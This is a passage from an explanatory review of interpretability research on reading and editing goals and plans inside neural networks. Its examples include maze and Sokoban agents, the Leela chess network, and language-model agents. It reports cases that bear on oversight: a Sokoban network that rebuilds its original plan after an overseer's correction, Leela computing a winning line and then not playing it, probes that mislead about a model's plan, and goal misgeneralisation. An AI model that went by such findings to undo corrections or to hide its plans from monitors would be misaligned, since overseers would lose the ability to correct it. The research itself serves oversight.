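### Whether the edits changed a goal

The edits to channel 55 may have changed the network's information about where the cheese is without changing its goal. Similarly, secretly moving a shop on a driver's map changes where the driver goes, but not what the driver wants to buy. The edits would redirect the mouse whether the channel represents a desire to reach a place or only the cheese's location.

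Most of the evidence suggests that the cheese vector records where the cheese is, rather than encoding a general desire for cheese. In many mazes, though not all, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position, whereas a general desire for cheese should not depend on where the cheese is. If the vector marks cheese where the network has already detected it, adding the vector would also be expected to have no effect. Mini and colleagues conclude that subtracting the vector probably removes the network's ability to detect cheese at that location.

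The experiment found where the network records the target of one of its goals and showed that people can overwrite it. This gives people real control over where the mouse goes, but no way to make it seek something the network has never had a reason to recognise, such as water. Reading channel 55 alone also wouldn't reliably predict the mouse's destination, because the channel marks the cheese even in mazes where the mouse goes to the corner. Those are the cases that matter, and predicting them requires knowing how the later layers use the information.

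A follow-up on the same network, *Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined the last convolutional layer, where several channels seem to stand for directions. High total activation in channel 121 means "go up". When the cheese was in its training region and this total was above 30, the way to the cheese was almost always up. With the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went up in about 95% of the decision squares where the total was that high, though this usually took it away from the cheese. Channel 73 does the same for "go right". In the unfamiliar mazes where its total was high, right led to the cheese in 33% of cases and to the corner in 67%.

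In a test on 1,000 mazes, setting channel 121 to zero raised the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40% to 52%. The vectors never achieved such an improvement. However, the cheese in these mazes was always in the bottom right corner, where a mouse starting from the bottom left rarely needs to go up. The edit removed a push that happened to be unhelpful there. It could easily do harm in a maze with the cheese at the top, so the result is better as evidence of where the error arises than as a fix.

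### Other networks and other games

Trim and Grayston (2024) also analysed a network trained on generated mazes in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They identified features for walls and pathways, and again found a bias towards the top right corner. This bias supports only the behavioural part of the earlier findings. Two attempts to extend the search for goals to more complicated games had mixed results.

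*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, concerns a game in which the agent must collect a blue, a green and a red key, in that order, before it reaches a gem. The agent's network had five convolutional layers, and the same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. If Mini and colleagues' result had carried over directly, each key would have had its own channels. Sparse autoencoders, trained to split the channels' activations into more specific features, didn't separate the objects either.

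The agent was nevertheless easy to redirect. In a maze with no locks and one object in each of four arms, it went to the blue key first 93% of the time. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made it go to the green key 94% of the time. Subtracting 5.8 sent it to the red key in only 52% of runs, and there was no good way to predict which number would select which object. A more principled edit used a pattern in the activations, which are strongly negative over the parts of the maze the agent has yet to visit and fade towards zero as it collects each object. Setting the activations for three arms to zero sent the agent into the fourth arm every time, though nothing blocked the other three. Zero is within the normal range of these activations, unlike the large values in most of the other edits, so this result is stronger evidence about how the network works. Most of the results come from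 a single snapshot of one network in training.

The other extension, *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, largely failed. It used Craftax, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft, and an agent with about 5 million weights built on a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Probes trained on the agent's activations predicted its likely goals with high accuracy. But probes trained on the raw description of the game did just as well, because the agent's surroundings and possessions usually show what it should do next. The probes' accuracy was therefore not evidence that the agent represented a goal. Steering the agent with the directions the probes found didn't change what it pursued.

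Changing the weights worked better. The researcher trained copies of the agent further on new rewards, such as one for hunting cows, and transplanted the weights that had changed back into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights, at most 1% of the total, was enough to make the original perform as well as the retrained copy. However, each set of weights was specific to one goal, and finding it required training a copy on that goal first. The researcher interprets the sets as reflexes that fire in certain situations, and found no common place in the network where any goal could be inserted.

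### Whether a network has one goal

Mini and colleagues concluded that their network has several goals that depend on context, and that it represents them in redundant and distributed ways. The network could also be described as having a single goal, in which the value of the cheese falls with distance and the value of the corner is constant. Both descriptions can fit the same journeys. The vectors give some support to the first, since researchers could separately suppress the pull of the cheese and strengthen the pull of the corner. Neither description is complete, because in some mazes the mouse settles somewhere other than the cheese or the corner.

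Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested on a much larger scale whether such mixtures have any order to them. They trained 108 agents to reach objects in small mazes, such as a red cross or a black diamond. Twelve learned to pursue one object, and the rest had a second stage of training on a further goal, which in some cases was the same object again. Every agent then faced 276 pairs of objects, 100 times each, including colours and shapes it had never met. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

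probability of choosing A over B = 1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

With scores of 2 and 1, for example, the agent would choose the first object 73% of the time. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 90% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required the agents to be this consistent. A list of scores is close to what Abel and Ho call the meaning of a goal, which is an ordering from better to worse. It describes these agents better than the name of any one object would. The scores come from behaviour alone, so they don't show how the networks store their preferences.

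The agents kept their preferences from the first training stage through the second, even for colours and shapes that the second stage never rewarded. If the two training objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the new feature, so reversing the order of the stages could change its final preferences considerably. Brown and Young could predict much of this from the training history with a simple model of how a few hidden values grow as the agent earns rewards.

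This makes one guess about the cheese network more plausible. The follow-up on channel 121 suggests that the mouse first learned to head for the corner and only later learned about cheese, and that training stopped once the mouse succeeded every time, before the older habit had gone. Nobody has checked this against snapshots of the network from early in training. If the guess is right, further training towards the correct goal can leave a wrong one in place, which could still steer the mouse in mazes that the new training doesn't cover.

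## Reading a plan before it is carried out

If people could read a system's plan, meaning a sequence of future actions, they could look for a harmful step and intervene before the system took it. Finding where a network records a target, as with channel 55 in the maze network, does not reveal what the network will do next. Reading the plan would help even if the system's goal were acceptable. The cleaning robot's route to a dust-free floor may run over the earring, and somebody who saw the route could pick the earring up first.

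Reading a plan in advance works only if the plan exists inside the system before it acts, people can decode it, and the system follows it. The best evidence that all three conditions can hold comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes around a walled grid until every box is on a target. The player cannot pull boxes or stand where there is a wall, so a box in a corner can never move again. Unless that corner is a target, the level is lost, but the game carries on, so one bad push can ruin a level long before anyone watching notices.

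The network in these studies, which Guez and colleagues designed in 2019, plays levels with four boxes and four targets in an 8 by 8 space. It has three layers, each with 32 channels laid out over the board like those in the maze network. Before each move it runs through all three layers three times. It carries activations over from one move to the next, which gives it a memory that the maze network lacked. It learned by reinforcement learning alone, without being given a simulator of the game or a planning procedure. It still plays as if it plans, and does better with extra time before its first move, but many learned rules of thumb might produce the same behaviour.

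### Decoding a plan and changing it

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions for saying that a model-free agent plans. It must form plans, it must evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does.

To test whether the agent forms plans, Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never, and the correct ones came from records of what the agent went on to do. Each probe received only the 32 activations at the square's position in one layer. Unlike the probes in the Craftax experiment, these did far better than probes trained on the board itself. Adding the activations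 from neighbouring squares barely helped, so the network seems to store its plan for a square at that square's position. When the researchers drew the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows mostly formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker, since it consists mostly of examples. In some levels the arrows first trace an obvious route that is blocked, then switch to a longer one that works. Bush and colleagues also made the agent wait for five steps at the start of 1,000 levels, and the arrows matched its later moves more closely as it waited. So the agent revises its plans, but it might do so without predicting where a bad plan would lead.

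To test whether the plans influence behaviour, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the activations along the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. Depending on which of the three layers they edited, the success rates were 94.6%, 90.1% and 98.8% for routes the agent had to walk, and 56.2%, 72.7% and 80.6% for routes a box had to take.

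Random patterns of similar size, used as a baseline, succeeded in about 30% of attempts on average, except for box routes in the third layer, where they succeeded in only 4.1%. The result for boxes is therefore very convincing in the third layer and much less so in the first. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the decoded arrows also moved to the long route, which suggests that the edit changed the plan and not just the next move. However, the levels were simple. For each type of route, the researchers rotated and mirrored 25 handmade designs to make 200 levels.

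### How far ahead the plan reaches

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports similar tests on standard levels of the hardest grade. A probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. It would be less reliable for a whole plan. With 90% accuracy per push and independent errors, it would predict all ten pushes in a ten-push plan correctly only 35% of the time. But an overseer worried about one push into a corner needs only that prediction to be right.

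Their edits to the box plan changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. Many of the failures were edits that would have got a box stuck, which the network tended not to carry out. The researchers therefore tried all three alternative directions for each box, and counted a success if any of them worked without an obvious dead end. This raised the rate to 82.5%. Editing the agent's own path worked much less often, in 7.1% of cases on average and 20.7% by the more generous count. When the researchers forced a poor plan on the network and then stopped, it usually formed a better one and followed that. This helps it solve puzzles, but it suggests that if an overseer corrects a plan only once, the network may later restore the original.

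The plan also takes time to form. The agent sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, even though it loses a tenth of a point for every step. During these circles, the decoded plan grew by 2.03 squares per step, compared with 1.37 at matching moments in other levels. Making the agent wait six steps at the start removed about three quarters of the early circles and raised its success rate by 4.7%. The agent seems to have learned in training to stall while its plan is unfinished.

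Someone who reads the plan at the first move may therefore be reading a draft. The probe scored 51% at the start of a circle and 68% at matching moments elsewhere, on a measure that penalises both missed moves and false alarms. In Sokoban, an overseer could make the agent wait, then read the plan before allowing the first push. It is harder to make a system wait when it has to respond quickly.

### Path channels

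A year later, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) showed that people can read this plan without a probe, because individual channels already contain it. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means that a box on that square will go right. The researchers inspected all 96 channels and classified 59 as path channels: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions. Of the other 37, some hold the agent's next move or the positions of targets, and the researchers found no pattern in 21.

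Short-term path channels cover roughly the next ten moves, and long-term ones cover moves about ten to fifty steps ahead. This lets the network plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times. The later move stays in a long-term channel until the earlier one is over, then passes to a short-term channel.

To test this classification, the researchers erased what a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute those channels from what remained. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 reduced it by 10.5%. Part of that gap could come from erasing more channels, so they also erased 37 path channels chosen at random, which reduced the solve rate by 41.3%. Most of the long-term plan is therefore in the path channels, though the others also contribute.

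They then edited channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take, using 10,000 moments from its games:

| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next move over the whole grid | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next move on the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box and agent path channels together | 88.1% |
| Box path channels | 86.3% |
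| Agent path channels | 53.2% |
| Activations, using the 2024 probe for boxes | 82.5% |
| Activations, using the 2024 probe for the agent | 20.7% |

The channels in the first two rows score highest but are the least useful for oversight, because they hold only the move that is about to happen. The path channels hold later moves, which an overseer would still have time to prevent. They also score higher than the probes, which put some weight on channels that merely correlate with the plan. The agent path channels score lower partly because they only matter when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was.

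### How the network builds a path

Small filters called kernels connect the channels, and each kernel passes values from a square to its neighbours. Taufeeque and colleagues found that some kernels start a path by marking squares next to boxes and targets. Others extend the path forwards from the box and backwards from the target until the two ends meet. The kernels that extend a path in a straight line are stronger than those that turn a corner, so the network favours straight routes.

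Suppose a row of five squares has a box on square 1 and a target on square 5. The box has to move right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the box-right channel should end up high on those four. Suppose also, with made-up weights, that each pass adds to a square's value half the value of the square on its left (the forward kernel) and half the value of the square on its right (the backward kernel), capping the total at 1. Stop signals hold the target's square and the square behind the box at zero.

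| Box-right channel | Square 1 (box) | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 | Square 5 (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| After one pass | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| After two passes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After one pass, the forward kernel has reached square 2 and the backward kernel has reached square 3, so the path is already complete but faint. After two passes, it is at full strength.

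If square 3 is a wall, the network marks it with a negative value, say a constant −2. On the first pass, square 2 gets 0.5 from the box and −1 from the wall, which makes −0.5. On the second pass, square 2 falls to −1 and the box's own square falls from 1 to 0.75. On the third, the box's square falls to 0.25. These drops on the box's square happen because the backward kernel passes the wall's negative effect back to it. If the "box-down" channel has a value of 0.3 on the box's square, down is now the stronger option. Further kernels make the directions suppress one another, so the network follows the strongest one and starts to build a route that goes down first.

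Taufeeque and colleagues tested this account of pruning by making the negative values positive. In one large level, the network then planned a route through a wall. Across 512 levels, the change stopped the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. Negative values in the short-term channels have other uses, such as suppressing rival directions, which may explain the lower figure.

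Another experiment revealed a small mismatch between the set goal and what the network does. Every move lowers the score, so the network should take short routes, and it usually does. But when the researchers started it with two routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each missing its last two squares, it took the longer one. The network takes whichever route connects to the target first and most strongly. This is normally the shorter route, because shorter routes need fewer passes to build. The mismatch is harmless, but it would be hard to notice from ordinary play.

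Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the network is a mesa-optimiser, the kind of learned searcher that Hubinger and colleagues described. The 2024 paper, which has several of the same authors, had tentatively concluded that the network does not search, because a probe detected no value attached to competing plans. Taufeeque and colleagues now argue that the strength of the path activations serves as a value. This is reasonable, since those strengths determine which route the network takes. But they are mixed in with the plan itself, and nobody has found a separate objective in this network that people could remove and replace.

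### Making the plan reach further

The network was trained only on 10 by 10 boards, including the outer walls, and it often fails on larger ones because its plans fade with distance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each square passes on 80% of the plan signal's strength to the next. After 20 squares, only about 1% would be left. Multiplying the kernels by 1.2 would raise the share passed on to 96%, leaving about 44% after 20 squares. Multiplying them by 1.4 would raise it to 112%, so the signal would grow with distance.

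Taufeeque and colleagues used this kind of scaling to get the network to solve a 40 by 40 level that it couldn't solve before. They give the factor as 1.4 in the main text but 1.2 in the appendix, which shows the network at 1.4 stuck in a loop on such a level, with chaotic activations elsewhere. The appendix is more detailed, and its factor fits the arithmetic above. To run the network on larger boards, they also had to replace its final component, which only accepts boards of the original size, with a small probe. Whichever factor is right, the researchers diagnosed a failure from the network's internals and fixed it without retraining, which is good evidence that they understood the mechanism. The scaled network still fails on even larger levels.

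Their explanation doesn't cover how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle or the agent by one square sometimes changes the chosen plan. They analyzed only one network in detail, though four others trained from different random starting points developed similar channels and kernels.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Earlier evidence of the same kind came from a much larger network that plays chess. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined the network in the chess engine Leela Chess Zero without the separate search program that normally accompanies it. The network has 109 million weights and chooses a move in a single pass through 15 layers. It keeps a separate set of activations for each of the board's 64 squares.

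They wanted positions where simple rules of thumb would fail, so from 900,000 online puzzles they kept about 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker version did not. In one of these, White gives up a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and a rook then delivers checkmate from h4. If Leela plays the knight move because of the checkmate, its activations for h4 should affect that choice before any rook has gone there.

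To test this, the researchers made a small change to each position that altered Leela's choice but hardly affected the weaker network. They then copied activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time. In the tenth layer, copying them at the destination of the player's second move (h4 in the example) typically reduced a 50% probability of the correct move to 13%. Copying them at even the most influential of the unrelated squares would reduce it only to about 37%. The researchers also found a component that often carries information from the destination of the second move back to that of the first. Cutting this one connection, out of about 1.5 million similar ones, reduced a 50% probability to 18% or less in over a tenth of the puzzles.

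A probe predicted the destination of that later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. The 92% applies only to hard puzzles that have a single best line of play and that Leela solves, so it doesn't measure how readable Leela is in an ordinary game. Jenner and colleagues also didn't test whether Leela compares different lines. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several and that it can process information up to seven moves ahead, though this varies a great deal with the position.

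A more troubling result for oversight is that Leela can work out a winning line and then not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move that each layer would choose if it were the last. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different one. All the signs of look-ahead were present in these puzzles, but later layers changed the move. Most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice, and Leela usually played a quieter move instead. When the researchers steered Leela away from its preference for safe play, it found the winning move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

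Anyone who read the winning line in these positions and expected Leela to play it would have been wrong. An overseer can be fairly confident that the Sokoban agent will follow the plan in its path channels, but Leela's decoded line is more like one influence among several on its move. Predicting the move also requires knowing how the network weighs that line against its other habits, and nobody has yet described the full procedure by which Leela looks ahead.

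### Rhymes and other plans in language models

Language models write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A rhyming couplet is a convenient test of whether they plan, because the second line has to lead up to a final word that rhymes with the first line. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) describes an experiment by Lindsey and colleagues (2025) on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for "rabbit" that controlled the rhyme. Intervening on such features changed both the final word and the words before it.

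Hanna and Ameisen argue that a model plans only if its representation of a future word causes it to write that word, which they call forward planning, and also shapes the earlier words so that the future word fits, which they call backward planning. Decoding a future word is not enough to show planning, because if a model always counts 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could predict its output many steps ahead even though the task requires no planning.

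They looked for both effects in the openly available Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In the simplest task, the model had to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The right article is "an" only because the next word is "accountant". The smallest models always wrote "a", and only the largest reliably wrote "an" when it was needed. The largest model had features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article. Setting such features to zero made the models worse at choosing "an", and multiplying them by five corrected many of the models' failures.

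Couplets gave a weaker result. The largest model rhymed about 60% of the time. When the researchers suppressed the features for one rhyme and boosted those for another, the larger models switched to the new rhyme in about 40% of cases, which is evidence of forward planning. But the altered lines led up to the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. The models seem to choose a sound early, but it has little effect on most of the line, and they pick a rhyming word near the end. In a few cases they did plan a short phrase such as "in the night".

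*Where's the Plan?* (May 2026) shows how a probe could mislead an overseer about a model's plan. In Qwen-3 models of up to 32 billion weights and Llama-3 models of up to 70 billion, the activations at the line break contain information about the coming rhyme. But interventions showed that the models do not rely on this information and instead keep using the activations at the last word of the first line.

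It is unclear why Claude 3.5 Haiku appeared to plan whole lines when these open models mostly do not. The models differ in size and training, and they were studied with different methods. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size within the Qwen-3 family, so results from models of this size may understate how much the far more capable systems of late 2026 plan. They also found different mechanisms for different tasks, so learning to read a model's plans for rhymes may not help with reading its other plans.

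### Why a grid makes plans easier to read

In networks that play Sokoban and chess, each square of the board has its own place, so researchers know where to look for plans involving that square. A language model's activations are arranged by position in the text, which doesn't show researchers where the model would store an intention to email a supplier next week, or whether it would store that intention in a single place.

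A grid also limits what a plan can contain. Bush and colleagues' probes assigned each square one of five labels, and every finished game supplied the correct ones. No such list exists for the steps open to an agent that can write code and send messages. Researchers have to decide in advance which steps to train a probe to detect, and the probe will miss any they didn't think of. Studies of rhyming avoid this problem because the researcher already knows which word has to rhyme and with what.

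An overseer who decodes a plan perfectly must still judge whether it would do harm. In Sokoban, the rules are fixed and the whole board is visible, so a simple program can tell that a push will trap a box in a corner. But whether an email does harm can depend on who reads it, what they already know and what they do next. An overseer might read "send the file to the supplier" correctly, days in advance, and still not realise that the file contains another customer's prices.

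## What can be read inside language-model agents, and why reading is not yet control

A language-model agent is a language model that acts in a loop. A program describes the situation in text, the model writes an action, and the program carries it out and describes the result. Researchers have started with simple tasks, where they know what to look for.

Arghal and colleagues gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, mazes drawn in text characters. At every step, the prompt contains the whole maze and an instruction to reach the goal square in as few moves as possible. The model writes out some reasoning and then chooses up, down, left or right. Its assigned goal therefore comes from an instruction rather than a reward.

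### How the agent behaves

The model's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time in the smallest mazes, 7 by 7 squares, and 78.7% of the time in the largest, 15 by 15. Walls affected its performance more than maze size did. All its moves were optimal in open grids, but only 66.6% were in mazes with no loops.

Reflecting or rotating the mazes, or swapping the start and the goal, made no statistically significant difference. This suggests the model doesn't depend on a particular layout, but it is weak evidence against a bias like the cheese-maze mouse's. If the goal is equally likely to be anywhere, a model that favours the top right will do better on some mazes after a rotation and worse on others, so its average performance will hardly change.

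The researchers also tested the model with keys. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its moves in this maze, 97.2% were optimal, but 75% of the rest went towards the key. A third maze had two equally short routes, with a useless key on one of them, and the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues don't report how often it took that route without the key there, so some of this may be a preference for the route. They suggest that the model learned in training to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this association, learned from unrelated text, competes with the goal in the prompt.

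### Reading the agent's map and its next moves

To find out what the model represents, Arghal and colleagues trained probes on its activations just before and just after its reasoning. One probe took the activations and a square's coordinates and predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or nothing. Before reasoning, a small neural network classified about 70% of squares correctly. In 11 by 11 mazes, it classified 75.7% correctly, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe.

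The better probe correctly identified the goal's square in 83% to 99% of cases, depending on the size of the maze, and the agent's in 72% to 100%, but it also gave those labels to neighbouring squares. When limited to a single square for each, it was off by less than two squares on average, even in the largest mazes. It identified walls much less reliably.

| What the probe reads | Before reasoning | After reasoning |
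|---|---|---|
| Contents of each square (share correct) | 75% | 60% |
| Distance to the goal (average error) | 3.16 steps | 2.67 steps |
| Next move (share correct) | 41.5% | 66.5% |

Reasoning thus seems to replace a rough map with information about the next move. After reasoning, the probe also became worse at locating the agent and the goal. Longer plans were only faintly detectable both before and after reasoning. Before reasoning, a probe predicted the next five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would be correct in 0.1%, but it is a weak baseline because a probe could beat it just by learning that agents often move in the same direction several times in a row.

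On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze would have been optimal in the maze the probe decoded. Arghal and colleagues infer that many errors come from an imprecise picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. But depending on the maze's size, 61% to 87% of the moves that looked like mistakes in the decoded maze were optimal in the real one. In most conditions, the real maze also explained the model's moves better than the decoded one did. The model must therefore use information that the probe misses.

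The researchers then tried to change the model's moves by taking pairs of mazes that called for different moves and copying activations from the model's run on one maze into its run on the other. Copying a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, even at the places where the probes had worked. Copying all the layers at once did change it, but this doesn't reveal which activations matter. If the copied activations cover the whole maze, copying them is close to showing the model the other maze.

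### Changing the text of the reasoning

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, studied the same model in a similar maze. They cut off its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move immediately. Its preferred move typically settled about halfway through the reasoning. In 753 decisions, the text also announced a choice at an identifiable point. The preference had almost always settled before that announcement, typically 523 tokens earlier. So someone who only reads the reasoning may learn of a decision well after the model has made it.

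The text still strongly influenced the model's move. When the researchers gave the model one maze and the beginning of its reasoning from another decision, it put a probability of 60% to 67% on the move from the other decision and 13% to 17% on its original one. Adding one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct usually changed its move. This happened every time when the model's probability for its eventual move was below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the move in 9.6% of cases.

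Editing activations worked far less well. With a probe on the last twelve tokens of reasoning, the researchers could estimate how decided the model was. But when they added a direction associated with a particular move at those tokens, the model chose that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as with a random direction. Replacing all the activations at those tokens, at the best layer they tested, worked in 20.8% of cases.

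This failure is less surprising than it looks, because how firmly a model has decided and what it has decided are separate pieces of information, and a place that reveals the first may not control the second. Okcu and colleagues claim only that the internal edits they tried did not work. Their text edits gave much better control, and anyone able to insert text into the reasoning could use them without understanding the model's internals.

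### When the activations favour the better action

An agent that chooses badly may lack the information to choose well, or it may have the information and not use it. In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to tell these two cases apart in GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights.

The experiments used two tasks. In the first, the agent crosses a 5 by 5 grid and sees only the adjacent squares, though the prompt lists everything it has seen so far. The smaller Qwen model reached the goal on only 12.6% of maps, and the other two on 54.6% and 58.1%. They often went back and forth between the same squares. The second task, WebShop, is a simulated online shop where the agent searches for a product that fits a description. It earns a reward between 0 and 1, depending on how well its purchase matches.

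Luo and colleagues first measured how good each action was. In the grid, they used the length of the remaining route on the map so far, treating unexplored squares as open. In WebShop, they let the model continue 40 times from each choice of product and averaged the rewards. They then trained linear probes to identify the better action from activations recorded before the model wrote anything.

In the grid, only the probe was right in 58.3% of decisions for the smaller Qwen model, 37.5% for GPT-OSS-20B and 34.2% for the larger Qwen model. Only the model was right in 0.1% to 1.8% of decisions. In WebShop, only the probe was right in 39.8% to 43.9% of decisions, and only the model in 8.3% to 12.7%. Luo and colleagues call this gap value-policy dissociation and conclude that agents can represent the value of their options without reliably acting on it.

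The probe may have computed the better action itself from raw information in the activations, instead of finding an evaluation that the model had already made. It learned from 1,200 maps with the right answers attached, while nobody trained the model on this task. The prompt lists the known obstacles, so the activations probably contain them in some form. Luo and colleagues' best evidence against this explanation is that the probe stayed accurate where an obstacle forced a detour. A linear probe isn't well suited to planning detours, though so small a grid may not require much planning.

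A similar gap appears in strategic games. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) compares the payoffs models got with the payoffs they could have got by responding optimally to the beliefs decoded from them. The models got lower payoffs, even though the hidden fact they needed was still decodable in the layers where they formed their action.

### Why a direction can predict a choice without controlling it

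Luo and colleagues tested whether they could improve an agent's choices by strengthening a signal in its activations that already favours the better action. They first made the smallest change to the activations that would raise the probe's reading by the desired amount. This had little effect on the model's preferences at any layer. Larger changes in the same direction worked at some layers, but not consistently.

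Their second method, Natural Value Transport, starts from the value instead. A probe predicts value from activations, whereas this method learns how activations usually change when value changes. In the grid, the researchers compared pairs of prompts that were identical except that one square was free in one and blocked in the other. In WebShop, they compared the activations for two products on the same page. For each comparison i, they recorded the difference in value, Δvᵢ, and the difference in activations, Δhᵢ. They then chose the matrix B that minimises

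Σᵢ wᵢ‖Δhᵢ − BΔvᵢ‖² + λ‖B‖².

The first term measures how badly B predicts the activation differences. The weights wᵢ stop WebShop pages with many products from dominating, and the second term penalises large entries in B. To raise an option's value by δv, the researchers add Bδv to the activations. (In the grid, Δv contains the probe's estimates for all four moves, so even this method depends on the probe.)

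An invented example shows why the two methods can differ. Suppose a model chooses between products A and B, and the difference between its activations for them consists of two numbers, h₁ and h₂. The model buys A if h₂ is positive and B if h₂ is negative, and h₁ has no effect on the choice.

| Value of A minus value of B | h₁ | h₂ | Model buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −2 | −1 | B (right) |
| −1 | −1 | −3 | B (right) |
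| 1 | 1 | −1 | B (wrong) |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | A (right) |

In every row h₁ equals the difference in value, so a probe that reads only h₁ predicts that difference perfectly, even in the third row, where the model makes a mistake. We could try to correct the mistake by adding 2 in the probe's direction, which changes (1, −1) to (3, −1). The probe now predicts that A is better by 3, but h₂ is still negative, so the model still buys B.

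We now fit the map from value to activations, with equal weights and no penalty. Each entry of B is the sum of Δv × h divided by the sum of Δv². For h₁ this is (4 + 1 + 1 + 4) ÷ 10 = 1, and for h₂ it is (2 + 3 − 1 + 6) ÷ 10 = 1. To raise the value by 2, we therefore add (2, 2) to the activations, which changes them from (1, −1) to (3, 1), and the model buys A.

The map works here because h₂ tends to rise with value, though not reliably. A probe gains nothing from using h₂ when another number tracks value perfectly. But the map changes everything that tends to vary with value, including things that have nothing to do with the choice.

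In the real models, Natural Value Transport moved preferences towards the better action more consistently than the probe's direction did, especially in later layers. Random changes of the same size and a scrambled version of the map did not consistently have this effect.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a similar result for concepts such as truthfulness and sentiment. In every model tested, the direction that best detected a concept differed from the one that best steered it. Steering worked better with directions closer to the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. For a concept that is either present or absent, Luo and colleagues' formula gives exactly this difference when the examples are paired, the penalty is zero, and the weights are equal.

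Researchers may also be able to predict where steering will work. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures how closely a concept's representation lines up with the model's output. Across 24 families of concepts in five models, this measure correlated with steering strength at 0.86 to 0.91. In the invented example, h₂ lines up with the output and h₁ does not.

### What steering gained

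Luo and colleagues combined the two tools into a controller. At each decision, a probe identified the better action and Natural Value Transport pushed the model towards it.

| Task and measure | Model | Episodes | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, success rate | Qwen2.5-7B | 100 | 14% | 30% |
| Grid, success rate | GPT-OSS-20B | 100 | 58% | 64% |
| Grid, success rate | Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 59% | 68% |
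| WebShop, average reward | Qwen2.5-7B | 671 | 0.473 | 0.501 |
| WebShop, average reward | GPT-OSS-20B | 503 | 0.417 | 0.458 |
| WebShop, average reward | Qwen2.5-32B | 454 | 0.358 | 0.452 |

Steering's largest gain in WebShop, from 0.358 to 0.452, compares the same model with and without steering on 454 episodes that all included a choice between several products. Over all 1,502 tasks, the unsteered model averages 0.293. If steering changed nothing in the other tasks, it would raise that average by only about 0.03. The smaller Qwen model averages 0.509 over all the tasks without steering.

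The larger model's main weakness is that it often browses without buying, and it makes a purchase in only 51.5% of tasks. It gets stuck in a loop in 29.4% of all tasks but in just 2.0% of the selected episodes, so the test mostly leaves this problem out. In the grid, two of the three gains are six and nine extra maps out of a hundred, which could be partly luck. The researchers also replaced any move into a known obstacle or off the board with the best-scoring valid move. If the unsteered runs didn't get the same correction, this would explain some of the improvement.

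The controller was useful because it made the agents better at the tasks people had set them, but it didn't change their goals. It also required a measure of which action was better, which is easy to supply when the task is to find the shortest route, but hard when people don't know the agent's goal or can't evaluate its actions.

### A case where the probe's direction did work

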